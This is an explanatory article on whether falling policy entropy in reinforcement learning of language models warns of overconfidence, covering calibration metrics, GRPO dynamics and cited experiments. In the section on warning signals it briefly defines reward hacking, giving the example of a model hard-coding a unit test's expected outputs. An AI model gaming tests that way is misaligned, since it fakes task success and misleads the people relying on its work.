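# Policy Entropy as a Warning Signal for Overconfidence in Reinforcement Learning of Language Models

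## What policy entropy, confidence and calibration measure

Policy entropy measures how widely a language model spreads probability over its possible next words, averaged over the text it writes during reinforcement learning. Engineers track this number, which usually falls as training proceeds. Models also tend to become overconfident during this training, meaning that they assign high probability to wrong answers. Logging entropy takes almost no extra computation, while checking confidence against accuracy requires a separate test with known answers, so an entropy curve that warned of overconfidence would be useful. It would be more useful still if it also warned of invented facts or cheating on the reward. Whether it can do any of this depends partly on definitions, because "entropy" and "confidence" each refer to several quantities, which can diverge.

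### How reinforcement learning moves the probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. From the text so far, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. A sampler then draws a token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token given the text so far. Before the softmax, the sampler divides the logits by a setting called the temperature. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and a temperature above 1 flattens it.

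Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the policy on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. The model writes a response, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and training makes rewarded responses more probable. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual binary reward, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for anything else. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a sound derivation, and a right answer gets the same reward whether the model gave it a probability of 0.5 or 0.99.

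Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used RLVR algorithm, scores each response against others for the same prompt. This score is the advantage, which Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, write as:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes eight responses to one problem and three are correct. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. Every token gets the advantage of its response, even if it contributed nothing to a correct answer. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the three correct responses and lowers that of the tokens in the five wrong ones. GRPO also limits how much one batch can change these probabilities.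 With the common setting of 0.2, a token in a correct response stops contributing to the update once its probability exceeds 1.2 times its value at sampling time, and a token in a wrong response stops contributing once its probability drops below 0.8 times that value. If all eight responses are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the group changes nothing.

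An update's effect on the spread of the distribution depends on which tokens it rewards or penalises. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four cases. Rewarding a probable token concentrates the distribution, and so does penalising an improbable one, because the probability it loses goes mostly to tokens that were already probable. Rewarding an improbable token or penalising a probable one spreads the distribution out. All four cases occur in every batch. Entropy falls when the concentrating updates outweigh the others, as they usually do in ordinary GRPO training.

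### From token entropy to the logged number

Token entropy measures the spread of the next-token distribution at one position. It is minus the sum of p log p over all tokens in the vocabulary, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For example, a model might continue the text "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" at probability 0.7, "Sydney" at 0.2 and "Melbourne" at 0.1. The three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to 0.80 nats. Three equal probabilities would give the maximum for three tokens, 1.10 nats, and a single token with probability 1 would give zero. If training raises either "Canberra" or "Sydney" to 0.98 and leaves 0.01 for each of the other two, token entropy drops to 0.11 nats. The result is the same in both cases because entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which token is correct.

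*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) notes that token entropy is a property of a position, not of a particular token, so the same token can appear at one position where the distribution is wide and at another where it is narrow.

Training systems average token entropy over the responses in a batch and log the result as policy entropy. The practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls entropy the most useful single diagnostic in reinforcement learning. According to the guide, a model with very low entropy produces nearly the same text every time, while one with very high entropy produces output that is close to random. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) plots a typical case, a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. Entropy started at about 0.25 nats, fell sharply within the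 first 50 steps and then settled near zero. Researchers call such a fall entropy collapse.

Papers also differ in how they average entropy. Xu and colleagues take the mean within each response and then average those means across responses, whereas Hao and colleagues average over all tokens in a group of responses. If one response has 100 tokens with a mean entropy of 0.1 nats and another has 900 tokens with a mean entropy of 0.5 nats, the first method gives 0.30 nats and the second gives 0.46.

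The logged average differs more from sequence entropy, which is the entropy of the distribution over whole responses. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) notes that the literature often calls both of them policy entropy. Sequence entropy equals the expected sum of the token entropies along a response, by the chain rule of probability, and the logged number divides that sum by length. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) explains, for a related measure, that the probability of a sequence shrinks exponentially with its length, so long responses would dominate without normalisation. But dividing also discards information about length, so the logged average can fall while sequence entropy rises. For example, if every response runs to 400 tokens at an average of 0.25 nats per token, sequence entropy is 100 nats. If training then lengthens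 every response to 1,200 tokens and halves the average to 0.125 nats, sequence entropy rises to 150 nats.

Total uncertainty also does not show whether an answer is right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about agents that call external tools, where the tools' outputs add to the total. An agent's total uncertainty over a course of action does not estimate the chance of success, because several different actions may all be valid and a low-entropy step may be a confident mistake.

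Yu and colleagues note that the average also combines successful and failed responses, and reasoning and formatting tokens. It combines different prompts too. If half the prompts in a batch average 0.05 nats and half average 0.45, the batch average is 0.25, the same as if every prompt averaged 0.25. Switching to easier prompts can also lower the average before the model has changed.

Sampling temperature also affects measured entropy, though less visibly. The training code in Bytedance's verl library divides the logits by the temperature before it computes entropy. In the Australian example, a temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, which lowers token entropy from 0.80 to 0.35 nats without changing the network's weights.

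### Three ways to read confidence

Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its answer being correct. Researchers estimate it from token probabilities, agreement between samples, or a confidence score the model writes in its response. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives a formula for each.

The token reading starts from the probabilities of the tokens that make up the answer. For a four-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the product is 0.62. Because the product shrinks as the answer gets longer, many researchers take the geometric mean instead, which is 0.89 here. The same answer can therefore count as fairly doubtful or fairly confident, depending on which token-based measure is used. Yaldiz and colleagues use the probability of a single token, the letter of the chosen option.

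Agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer when the model is asked the same question many times. If 40 out of 50 samples agree, confidence is 0.8. Answer entropy, the spread of final answers across such samples, is closely related to agreement but not to the logged average. Stated confidence requires only a prompt that asks the model to write its answer and then a probability that the answer is correct.

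Measurements of a model's confidence can differ even when its answers are identical. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question-answering datasets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. After a bare question, token probability averaged 0.149 and was below the models' accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings. After the prompt that had produced the answer, it averaged 0.732 and was above their accuracy in all 20. In 8 settings, the change reversed whether stated confidence or token probability was better calibrated. A claim that a model "became overconfident" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how confidence was measured.

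Agreement between samples has a different weakness, because a model can repeat the same mistake. Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) analysed runs with 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the samples from OpenAI's 2025 model gpt-4.1 agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

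### Calibration and ranking

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy: of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8, about 80% are right. Overconfidence is the kind of miscalibration in which confidence exceeds accuracy. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the answers. Here is a case with 100 answers and two bins:

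| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Low | 40 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

ECE is 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19. It includes the errors from both the high bin, which is overconfident, and the low bin, which is underconfident. Ma and colleagues also report positive calibration error, which includes only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, so here it is 0.15.

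AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a user can tell from confidence which answers to distrust, which neither of the other two numbers measures. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. If all answers in a bin of the table share one confidence value, and ties count half, AUROC is 0.53, so this model's confidence hardly separates right answers from wrong ones.

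Calibration can be perfect while ranking fails, and vice versa. A model that is right 68% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.68 has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. A model that gives its right answers 0.99 and its wrong ones 0.98 ranks them perfectly, but it is badly overconfident if it is often wrong.

ECE can also improve during training without confidence becoming any better at showing which answers are wrong. When a model is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so it falls if accuracy rises and confidence stays the same. A model that assigns 0.98 confidence to every answer has an ECE of 0.38 at 60% accuracy and 0.18 at 80% accuracy, though its confidence carries no information about which answers are wrong in either case. Yaldiz and colleagues observed a similar pattern on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice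 test of everyday reasoning. GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 67.5% to 73.7% and lowered its ECE from 29.9 to 24.4 percentage points. Most confidence values stayed near 1, as they had been before training, and the 5.5-point fall in ECE was close to the 6.2-point gain in accuracy.

Ma and colleagues introduce positive calibration error partly because of this problem, but the measure does not remove it. In the example with confidence fixed at 0.98, no bin is underconfident, so positive calibration error falls by exactly as much as ECE. The measure is more informative when it rises even though accuracy has improved. In Ma and colleagues' GRPO run on Qwen3-8B, tested on competition mathematics, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and positive calibration error from 0.312 to 0.362, because confidence increased more than accuracy did.

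### What a warning signal must do

Entropy might signal harms such as miscalibration and hallucination. A model hallucinates when it produces a plausible but false statement where it could have admitted uncertainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute the persistence of hallucination to training and evaluation that reward guessing.

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as raising the measured reward by a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the example of a model that hard-codes a unit test's expected outputs instead of writing a correct program.

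To warn of any of these, a signal has to move before the harm. A signal that moves at the same time only detects it. Economists who look for signs of banking crises work under the same constraint, and *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), from the Bank for International Settlements, turns timing and stability into statistical criteria. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) show how easily evaluations confuse detection with warning. They studied responses that fall into endless repetition. A rule that merely checked whether a response had reached the length limit identified these almost perfectly by AUROC, but only after the whole response had been generated. Average entropy over the most recent tokens was among six simple monitors that warned little more often than random alarms. The experiment concerns failures within a single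 response, so it doesn't show whether a training curve can give early warning, but the distinction between detection and warning applies there too.

The signal must also raise few false alarms in healthy runs. De Negri and colleagues set the alarm threshold on separate data, at a false-alarm rate chosen in advance, so that no one can pick a flattering threshold afterwards. This requirement is hard to meet on real training runs. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on 100 failed runs and 200 healthy ones, allowing one false alarm per five healthy runs. The best monitor caught 41% of the failures, not counting a threshold on KL divergence (a measure of the distance between two probability distributions). That threshold did better, but the researchers had used the same criterion to label 38 of the failures.

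Narrower rules can work well on the specific failure they were built to detect. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a rule for agents that earn reward for predicting what happens next. The rule raises an alarm when entropy has declined, the prediction score is at least 0.95 and episodes run to at least 95% of their maximum length. With thresholds set from four collapsed runs, it flagged three further collapses 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs. Three collapses are a small sample, and entropy declines in most healthy runs too, so the other two conditions probably account for much of the rule's ability to distinguish collapsing runs from healthy ones.

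Finally, a signal has to mean the same thing across models and algorithms. De Negri and colleagues trained monitors that read a model's internal activations. In Apertus and Llama, the monitors gave a warning before most repetition loops, but in Mistral they mostly did so after the loop had begun. Entropy values depend on the units used in the log and on the temperature. An alarm set to trigger below 0.5 nats would not trigger on the Australian example at temperature 1 but would at temperature 0.5, even though the network is the same.

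## The view that falling entropy warns of overconfidence

On this view, falling entropy can warn of overconfidence because the updates that lower entropy also raise the probability a model gives to its own output. Some researchers build this link into their definitions. Xu and colleagues equate smaller token entropy with higher confidence, and Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, write that the early drop in entropy leads to "an overly confident policy model". Defining confidence this way doesn't prove that a model is overconfident, since a model that has learned the right answers ought to be confident. Better support comes from a formula for when entropy falls and from an experiment in which researchers raised and lowered entropy and compared the models' confidence.

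### The covariance law

Consider one position in a response, where token a has logit z_a and probability p_a. An update changes each logit by some amount Δz_a. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average. That average weights each token by its probability. For a small update:

change in p_a ≈ p_a × (Δz_a − average Δz)

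Entropy is minus the sum of p log p, so a small change in the probabilities alters it by minus the sum of (change in p_a) × (log p_a + 1). The probabilities still add up to 1 after the update, so their changes add up to zero and the "+ 1" drops out. Substituting the first formula gives:

change in entropy ≈ −Σ p_a × (Δz_a − average Δz) × log p_a = −Cov(log p, Δz)

When the update mostly raises the logits of tokens that were already likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls, but when it mostly raises the logits of unlikely tokens, the covariance is negative and entropy rises. Cui and colleagues prove the law by adapting a derivation by Jiacai Liu, and *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) derives the same relation in continuous time for whole responses.

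A policy with two tokens, at probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, is enough to check the formula. Its entropy is 0.500 nats. Raising the more likely token's logit by 0.5 moves the probabilities to 0.868 and 0.132 and cuts entropy to 0.390, a fall of 0.111 when calculated from unrounded values. The log-probabilities are −0.223 and −1.609, with an average of −0.500, and the logit changes are 0.5 and 0, with an average of 0.4. The covariance is therefore 0.8 × 0.277 × 0.1 + 0.2 × (−1.109) × (−0.4) = 0.111, which matches the actual fall. The match is this close partly by luck. If the less likely token's logit rises by 0.5 instead, the formula gives an entropy rise of 0.111, but the actual rise is 0.103. If the more likely token's logit rises by 2, the formula gives a fall of 0.444, but the actual fall is 0.356.

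Applying the law to training requires knowing the logit changes. Under the basic policy-gradient method, a token's logit changes on average by the learning rate times its probability times its advantage. Suppose the token with probability 0.8 is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the other earns 0. The mean reward is 0.8, the advantages are +0.2 and −0.8, and entropy falls by 0.071 nats per unit of learning rate. If the token with probability 0.2 is correct instead, the advantages are −0.2 and +0.8, and entropy rises at the same rate.

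Entropy falls at first because the model's preferences were already right. Cui and colleagues interpret the high covariance early in training as a sign of good calibration, and they measured higher covariance on easy prompts than on hard ones. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, also conclude that a base model well calibrated to the reward will lose entropy. So entropy can fall early in training even when the model's confidence is fully justified.

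The model becomes overconfident if the sharpening continues beyond what its accuracy justifies. Suppose the model cannot tell apart a group of yes-or-no questions, and "yes" is right for 80% of them. A calibrated model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8. But if the model gives "yes" a probability of p, its expected reward is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, which increases until p reaches 1. Training therefore pushes entropy from 0.500 nats to zero, and confidence ends 0.2 above accuracy. In a case like this, the same change in p lowers entropy and makes the model overconfident, which is the best theoretical argument for the view.

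Measurements support the law only in part. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, making one update per batch and treating each whole response as a single action. The covariance and the loss of entropy at each step followed similar curves, high at first and then lower, and the covariance stayed positive throughout. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026), a related per-token estimate, summed over training, followed the observed entropy until the reward collapsed. But in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Jin, Gao and colleagues measured the covariance in five training set-ups and found only weak rank correlations with the change in entropy.

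The law explains well why entropy tends to fall, but it poorly predicts the next step of a particular run. Jin and colleagues suspect that the optimiser is the cause. The derivation assumes plain gradient steps, whereas language models usually train with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step according to its past gradients. The relation between entropy and the actual logit changes doesn't depend on the optimiser, but replacing those changes with advantages is doubtful. The derivation also assumes that each context has its own separate logits, although in a real network one update alters the predictions in many contexts at once.

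### What speeds or slows the collapse

Jin and colleagues trace the collapse in entropy to tokens with positive advantages. When the model samples such a token, the update raises that token's logit and lowers all the others. The model samples likely tokens most often, so they gain most often. A negative advantage reverses the signs, so it usually moves probability from likely tokens to the rest.

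But frequency alone cannot explain the collapse. In the two-token policy, sampling a token with an advantage of +1 raises its logit and lowers the other by equal amounts, proportional to 0.2 for the likelier token and 0.8 for the rarer one. The rarer token's update is four times as large but happens a quarter as often, so the effects cancel on average if both tokens have the same advantage. One cause of imbalance is that likely tokens are more often right, as the covariance law requires. Another is clipping, which removes many of the large updates towards rare tokens.

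Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, making four updates per batch. Entropy ended at 0.018 nats when they trained on all tokens and 0.015 when they trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, but 0.884 when they trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantages. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Meta, the corresponding values were 0.038, 0.028 and 2.180.

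Clipping limits affect rare and common tokens differently. With the usual setting of 0.2, a token at probability 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012. For a token at 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which is above any possible probability and so never affects it. Raising the upper setting to 0.28, a variant called Clip-Higher, lets training increase the probabilities of rare rewarded tokens further, and in Jin and colleagues' run entropy then grew instead of collapsing. Raising the lower setting to 0.28 lets training reduce the probabilities of rare penalised tokens further, and that made the collapse slightly worse. Petrenko and colleagues prove that clipping also bounds how fast entropy can change. With both settings at 0.2, the entropy at a position can rise or fall by at most 20% per batch. This bound is loose, since ten batches of maximum loss would leave only 11% of the starting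 entropy.

More updates per batch strengthen whichever entropy trend is already present. GRPO collects a batch of responses, splits it into parts and updates the model once on each part, so the later updates use responses that a slightly older model wrote. Final entropy fell from 0.118 nats with one update per batch to 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. Under Clip-Higher, where entropy was already growing, extra updates made it grow faster. In Petrenko and colleagues' runs, GRPO with two passes over each batch lost nearly 90% of its entropy, while a related algorithm that made a single pass lost considerably less.

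Narrow training data has a similar effect. Jin and colleagues repeated the one-update run on smaller sets of problems, chosen either at random or from the largest clusters of similar problems. Entropy ended at 0.118 nats with the full set, 0.029 with 616 random problems, and 0.024 with 616 clustered problems. The clustered sets gave lower entropy than random sets of the same size in four of five comparisons. However, the model trained on 616 clustered problems averaged 45.1% on the mathematics tests, compared with 44.1% for the model trained on the full set.

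The table below lists final entropy for Jin and colleagues' main Qwen runs, with average accuracy over five mathematics tests. Before training, the model scored 20.4%.

| Training variant | Updates per batch | Final entropy (nats) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only zero or negative advantages | 4 | 0.884 | 42.7 |
| Clip-Higher (upper setting 0.28) | 4 | 0.539 | 44.0 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus, target 0.366 | 4 | 0.309 | 45.4 |
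| Adaptive entropy bonus, target 0.2 | 4 | 0.197 | 43.1 |
| Standard GRPO | 1 | 0.118 | 44.1 |
| No clipping | 4 | 0.067 | 45.0 |
| Lower setting 0.12 | 4 | 0.047 | 42.2 |
| Standard GRPO | 2 | 0.023 | 44.8 |
| Standard GRPO | 4 | 0.018 | 45.0 |
| Lower setting 0.28 | 4 | 0.016 | 43.9 |
| Only zero or positive advantages | 4 | 0.015 | 42.3 |

Final entropy varies by a factor of about 60 across these runs, while accuracy stays within about three points.

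Even the number format can change whether entropy rises or falls. Much training software rounds log-probabilities to bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps few significant digits. Petrenko and colleagues show that this rounding inflates the measured ratio between new and old probabilities, so rewarded tokens reach the upper clipping limit too early and penalised ones reach the lower limit too late, both of which reduce entropy. Entropy had collapsed in a run with a raised upper limit, but it rose when they removed the rounding and trained in a more precise 16-bit format. They conclude that some collapses in the literature may have been numerical artefacts. The model's probabilities did concentrate in such runs, so the loss of entropy was real, but it was caused by the software rather than the data or reward.

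The collapse also starts at a small number of tokens. Cui and colleagues computed each token's contribution to the covariance at the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B. The average was 0.003, while the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.654. Their method, KL-Cov, penalises changes only to the tokens with the highest covariance, which make up 0.2% of all tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model. It kept entropy at more than ten times the level at which ordinary GRPO settled, and it raised average accuracy over seven tests from 38.6% to 40.6%. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Bunch* (Jang, Lee and Kim, 2026) attributes the collapse to "premature overconfidence" at a small number of decision points, and its remedy acts on about 5% of tokens. This partly supports the view, because it places the loss of entropy where the model chooses between lines of reasoning. It also means that an average over all tokens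 is an insensitive measure of that loss.

### Trading entropy for accuracy

Cui and colleagues also report a simple relation between policy entropy H and accuracy R on held-out problems:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training data. The researchers fitted the curve to 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families. They trained the models on mathematics and code, without an entropy bonus or a penalty for moving away from the starting model. On Qwen2.5-7B, three different algorithms gave the same curve. Accuracy rises as entropy falls, with diminishing returns. It rises by 0.54a as entropy falls from 0.5 to 0.1 nats, but by only another 0.11a as entropy falls from 0.1 to zero. At zero entropy, accuracy reaches its ceiling of b − a.

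The fit was good enough that Cui and colleagues could use the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models to predict accuracy over the next 200, with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in code. Averaged over all 11 models, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps.

The relation predicts accuracy, not calibration directly, but it supports an argument about overconfidence. At zero entropy the model always writes the same response to a given prompt, so its confidence is 1, whether measured by token probability or by agreement between samples, while its accuracy is only b − a. If this ceiling is 45%, confidence exceeds accuracy by 55 percentage points. Real runs stop before entropy reaches zero, and a small entropy per token can add up over a long response. A response of 1,000 tokens at 0.018 nats per token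 has 18 nats of sequence entropy, so different samples can still reach different answers.

The curve also depends on the training setup. Cui and colleagues caution that it may not be universal, because other researchers who used different starting models or data from other policies saw different entropy patterns. Jin and colleagues found a counterexample using an adaptive entropy bonus, which switches on when entropy drops below a target and strengthens for as long as it stays there. They set the target to 0.366 nats, the model's entropy before training. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems kept improving and overtook that of the run without the bonus. Low entropy is therefore a common by-product of higher accuracy under standard GRPO, but accuracy can improve without it.

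### Does maximising reward require a deterministic policy?

A shorter argument for the view doesn't depend on these details. If the best policy under the reward is deterministic, training must eventually drive entropy to zero and confidence to 1. Petrenko and colleagues call it trivial that the optimal solution to a finite decision process is a deterministic policy. Some optimal policy is always deterministic, but that doesn't mean every optimal policy is.

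RLVR maximises expected reward, which is the sum of each possible response's probability times its reward. With a binary reward, this is the total probability of the correct responses. Suppose a problem has 100 correct derivations. A policy that always writes the same one has a sequence entropy of zero, while a policy that writes each of them 1% of the time has a sequence entropy of 4.61 nats. Both have an expected reward of 1, so the objective doesn't favour either policy.

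The basic policy-gradient update can make a model increasingly favor one correct response over another that is equally good. Suppose a model gives one correct response a probability of 0.6, another correct response 0.15 and a wrong response 0.25. The mean reward is 0.75, so both correct responses have an advantage of +0.25. The update multiplies advantage by probability, so at a learning rate of 1 the logit of the common correct response rises by 0.15 and that of the rare one by 0.0375. The ratio between their probabilities grows from 4.0 to 4.5. Under the natural policy gradient, a variant in which the logit change depends on the advantage alone, the ratio would stay at 4.0. Once every sampled response is correct, the advantages are zero, and nothing in the reward restores the rarer solution.

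Jin and colleagues' Clip-Higher run confirms on a real model that entropy collapse comes from the learning dynamics and not from the objective. Clip-Higher changes only the update rule, not the reward, yet entropy ended at 0.539 nats instead of 0.018, with accuracy only one point lower.

The objective does constrain the final answer, though. If a problem has only one correct answer, the model must give that answer every time to earn maximal reward, whatever derivation it writes. On the yes-or-no questions that the model could not tell apart, the optimal policy was to always answer "yes", even though "yes" was right only 80% of the time. Maximising reward can therefore make the model unjustifiably certain of its answers while leaving the wording and derivation free to vary. Most tokens in a long response belong to the derivation, so policy entropy could stay high while the model becomes overconfident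 about its answers, which is an important weakness in using falling entropy as a warning.

### Pushing entropy up and down

The most direct evidence for the view comes from Jin and colleagues' comparison of four GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They added policy entropy to the training objective, multiplied by a coefficient of 0.002, 0.001, 0 or −0.001. A positive coefficient rewards higher entropy and a negative one penalises it. Entropy collapsed with a coefficient of 0 and collapsed further at −0.001. A coefficient of 0.001 softened the collapse, and at 0.002 entropy kept rising later in training. These effects depend on the set-up, and in Cui and colleagues' runs a coefficient of 0.001 had little influence.

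Jin and colleagues then computed the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect responses, both for each trained model and for the model before training. The original model generally gave its correct responses higher probabilities than its incorrect ones. GRPO raised the probabilities of both kinds and narrowed the gap between them, so a response's probability became a less reliable sign of whether it was correct. Both changes were strongest at −0.001, followed by 0, 0.001 and 0.002, the same order as for entropy collapse.

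This is stronger evidence than an ordinary correlation because Jin and colleagues set the coefficient themselves and kept the rest of the training the same, so easier data or a better starting model is unlikely to explain the differences between runs. Part of the result also held in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where GRPO again raised the probabilities of both right and wrong responses and narrowed the gap. Training only on zero or positive advantages narrowed the gap more than GRPO did, while training only on zero or negative advantages left it wider. The researchers did not repeat the four coefficients on Llama, so the ordering rests on four runs of one model.

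A more serious problem is that the measure of confidence is largely the same quantity as policy entropy, with the sign reversed. When a model samples a token from its own distribution, the expected value of minus the token's log-probability is, by definition, the entropy at that position. Jin and colleagues sampled their test responses at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded, so the log-probability per token, averaged over many responses, must be close to minus policy entropy, apart from differences in the prompts and in the weighting of long responses. A run with lower entropy will therefore show higher log-probabilities almost automatically, which largely explains the matching order of entropy and "overconfidence".

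The narrowing gap between correct and incorrect responses is more informative than falling entropy, because entropy doesn't depend on which responses are correct. But a narrowing gap isn't necessarily a sign of overconfidence either. Log-probabilities cannot exceed zero, so when training pushes all of them towards zero, the distances between them tend to shrink. Suppose correct responses average −0.30 and incorrect ones −0.50 before training, and −0.02 and −0.04 afterwards. The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.02, but AUROC remains 1 if every correct response still scores above every incorrect one. Jin and colleagues report the distributions but neither AUROC nor ECE. Their result would be much more convincing if they had compared confidence with accuracy directly, as Ma and colleagues did in their GRPO run, where confidence rose faster than accuracy.

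One of the Llama runs also fits the view badly. Training only on zero or negative advantages made entropy fluctuate widely and end at 2.180 nats, far above its level under standard GRPO. Yet the average probabilities of both correct and incorrect responses were higher than in the original model. This mismatch may arise because Jin and colleagues evaluated the checkpoint that did best on a validation set, not the last one, so the probabilities and the final entropy may come from different points in training. Even so, someone who relied on the final entropy would have concluded that the model was less confident than before training.

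The experiment doesn't test for early warning either. It compares models only after training, so it cannot show whether entropy changed before confidence did. The measure of confidence in these runs is so close to entropy that the two should move together, so entropy could at best detect overconfidence, not predict it. Cui and colleagues' results add a practical difficulty. Entropy collapsed in all of their runs, and most of the fall came while accuracy was improving fastest, so an alarm triggered by the fall would have gone off in every run while training was still working well.

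### Entropy and accuracy from task to task

Whether a fall in entropy signals overconfidence depends on what happens to accuracy at the same time. Jin and colleagues compared entropy with accuracy for individual questions and for whole tests. For individual questions they used prompt entropy, the spread of the model's predictions over the words of the question, and found almost no relation to how often the model answered correctly. The rank correlation averaged 0.07 for Qwen and 0.21 for Llama over three mathematics tests, and it stayed small throughout training. A question with unusual wording is not necessarily hard. The logged entropy of responses could still be more strongly related to accuracy.

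They correlated each model's entropy with its scores on whole tests. Avg@64 is the average accuracy over 64 samples per question, and Pass@64 is the share of questions that the model solves at least once in 64 attempts. The first five tests cover mathematics, like the training data, while LiveCodeBench tests programming and IF-Eval tests instruction following.

| Test | Qwen, Avg@64 | Qwen, Pass@64 | Llama, Avg@64 | Llama, Pass@64 |
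|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +0.42 | +0.13 | −0.09 | +0.39 |
| AIME 2025 | +0.05 | +0.25 | −0.35 | −0.46 |
| MATH500 | +0.09 | +0.46 | −0.03 | −0.31 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | +0.59 | +0.03 | −0.26 |
| Minerva | −0.15 | +0.57 | −0.49 | −0.12 |
| LiveCodeBench | −0.89 | −0.19 | −0.54 | −0.89 |
| IF-Eval | +0.63 | −0.32 | −0.83 | +0.46 |

The correlation between entropy and Qwen's average accuracy ranges from −0.89 on programming to +0.63 on instruction following (IF-Eval). Lower entropy went with better programming, so accuracy may have kept pace with the rise in confidence there. On IF-Eval, lower entropy went with worse performance, which would widen the gap between confidence and accuracy. The same entropy curve can therefore accompany improving calibration on one task and worsening calibration on another. The relationship also differs between models. Llama's correlation on IF-Eval is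 −0.83, though this value is rough because Jin and colleagues trained only six variants of Llama.

Some runs also fail while entropy rises. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* describes runs on two models in which entropy rose sharply as the reward suddenly began to collapse. An alarm that responds only to falling entropy would have missed these failures. Holding back the tokens with the largest predicted increases in entropy made training more stable, while holding back those with the largest predicted decreases made the collapse happen sooner.

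## The view that entropy measures exploration and not whether confidence is deserved

Training runs can fail whether entropy rises or falls, which is hard to explain if entropy measures how much confidence is justified. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a line of research that goes back to 2008, entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its choices, and researchers raise it so that the policy tries more alternatives. On this view, a fall in entropy shows that exploration has narrowed, but not whether the remaining confidence is justified. The mathematics of the objective largely supports this view, though it does not rule out a correlation between entropy and overconfidence in practice.

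### Reward plus entropy

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises expected reward. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning also pays the policy for being random. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, present an algorithm of this kind for controlling simulated bodies, with the objective:

expected sum over all steps of (reward + α × entropy of the policy at that step)

The constant α, also called a temperature, sets how much reward one nat of entropy is worth in the training objective. It is separate from the sampling temperature, which divides a language model's logits. When α is zero, the objective is ordinary expected reward.

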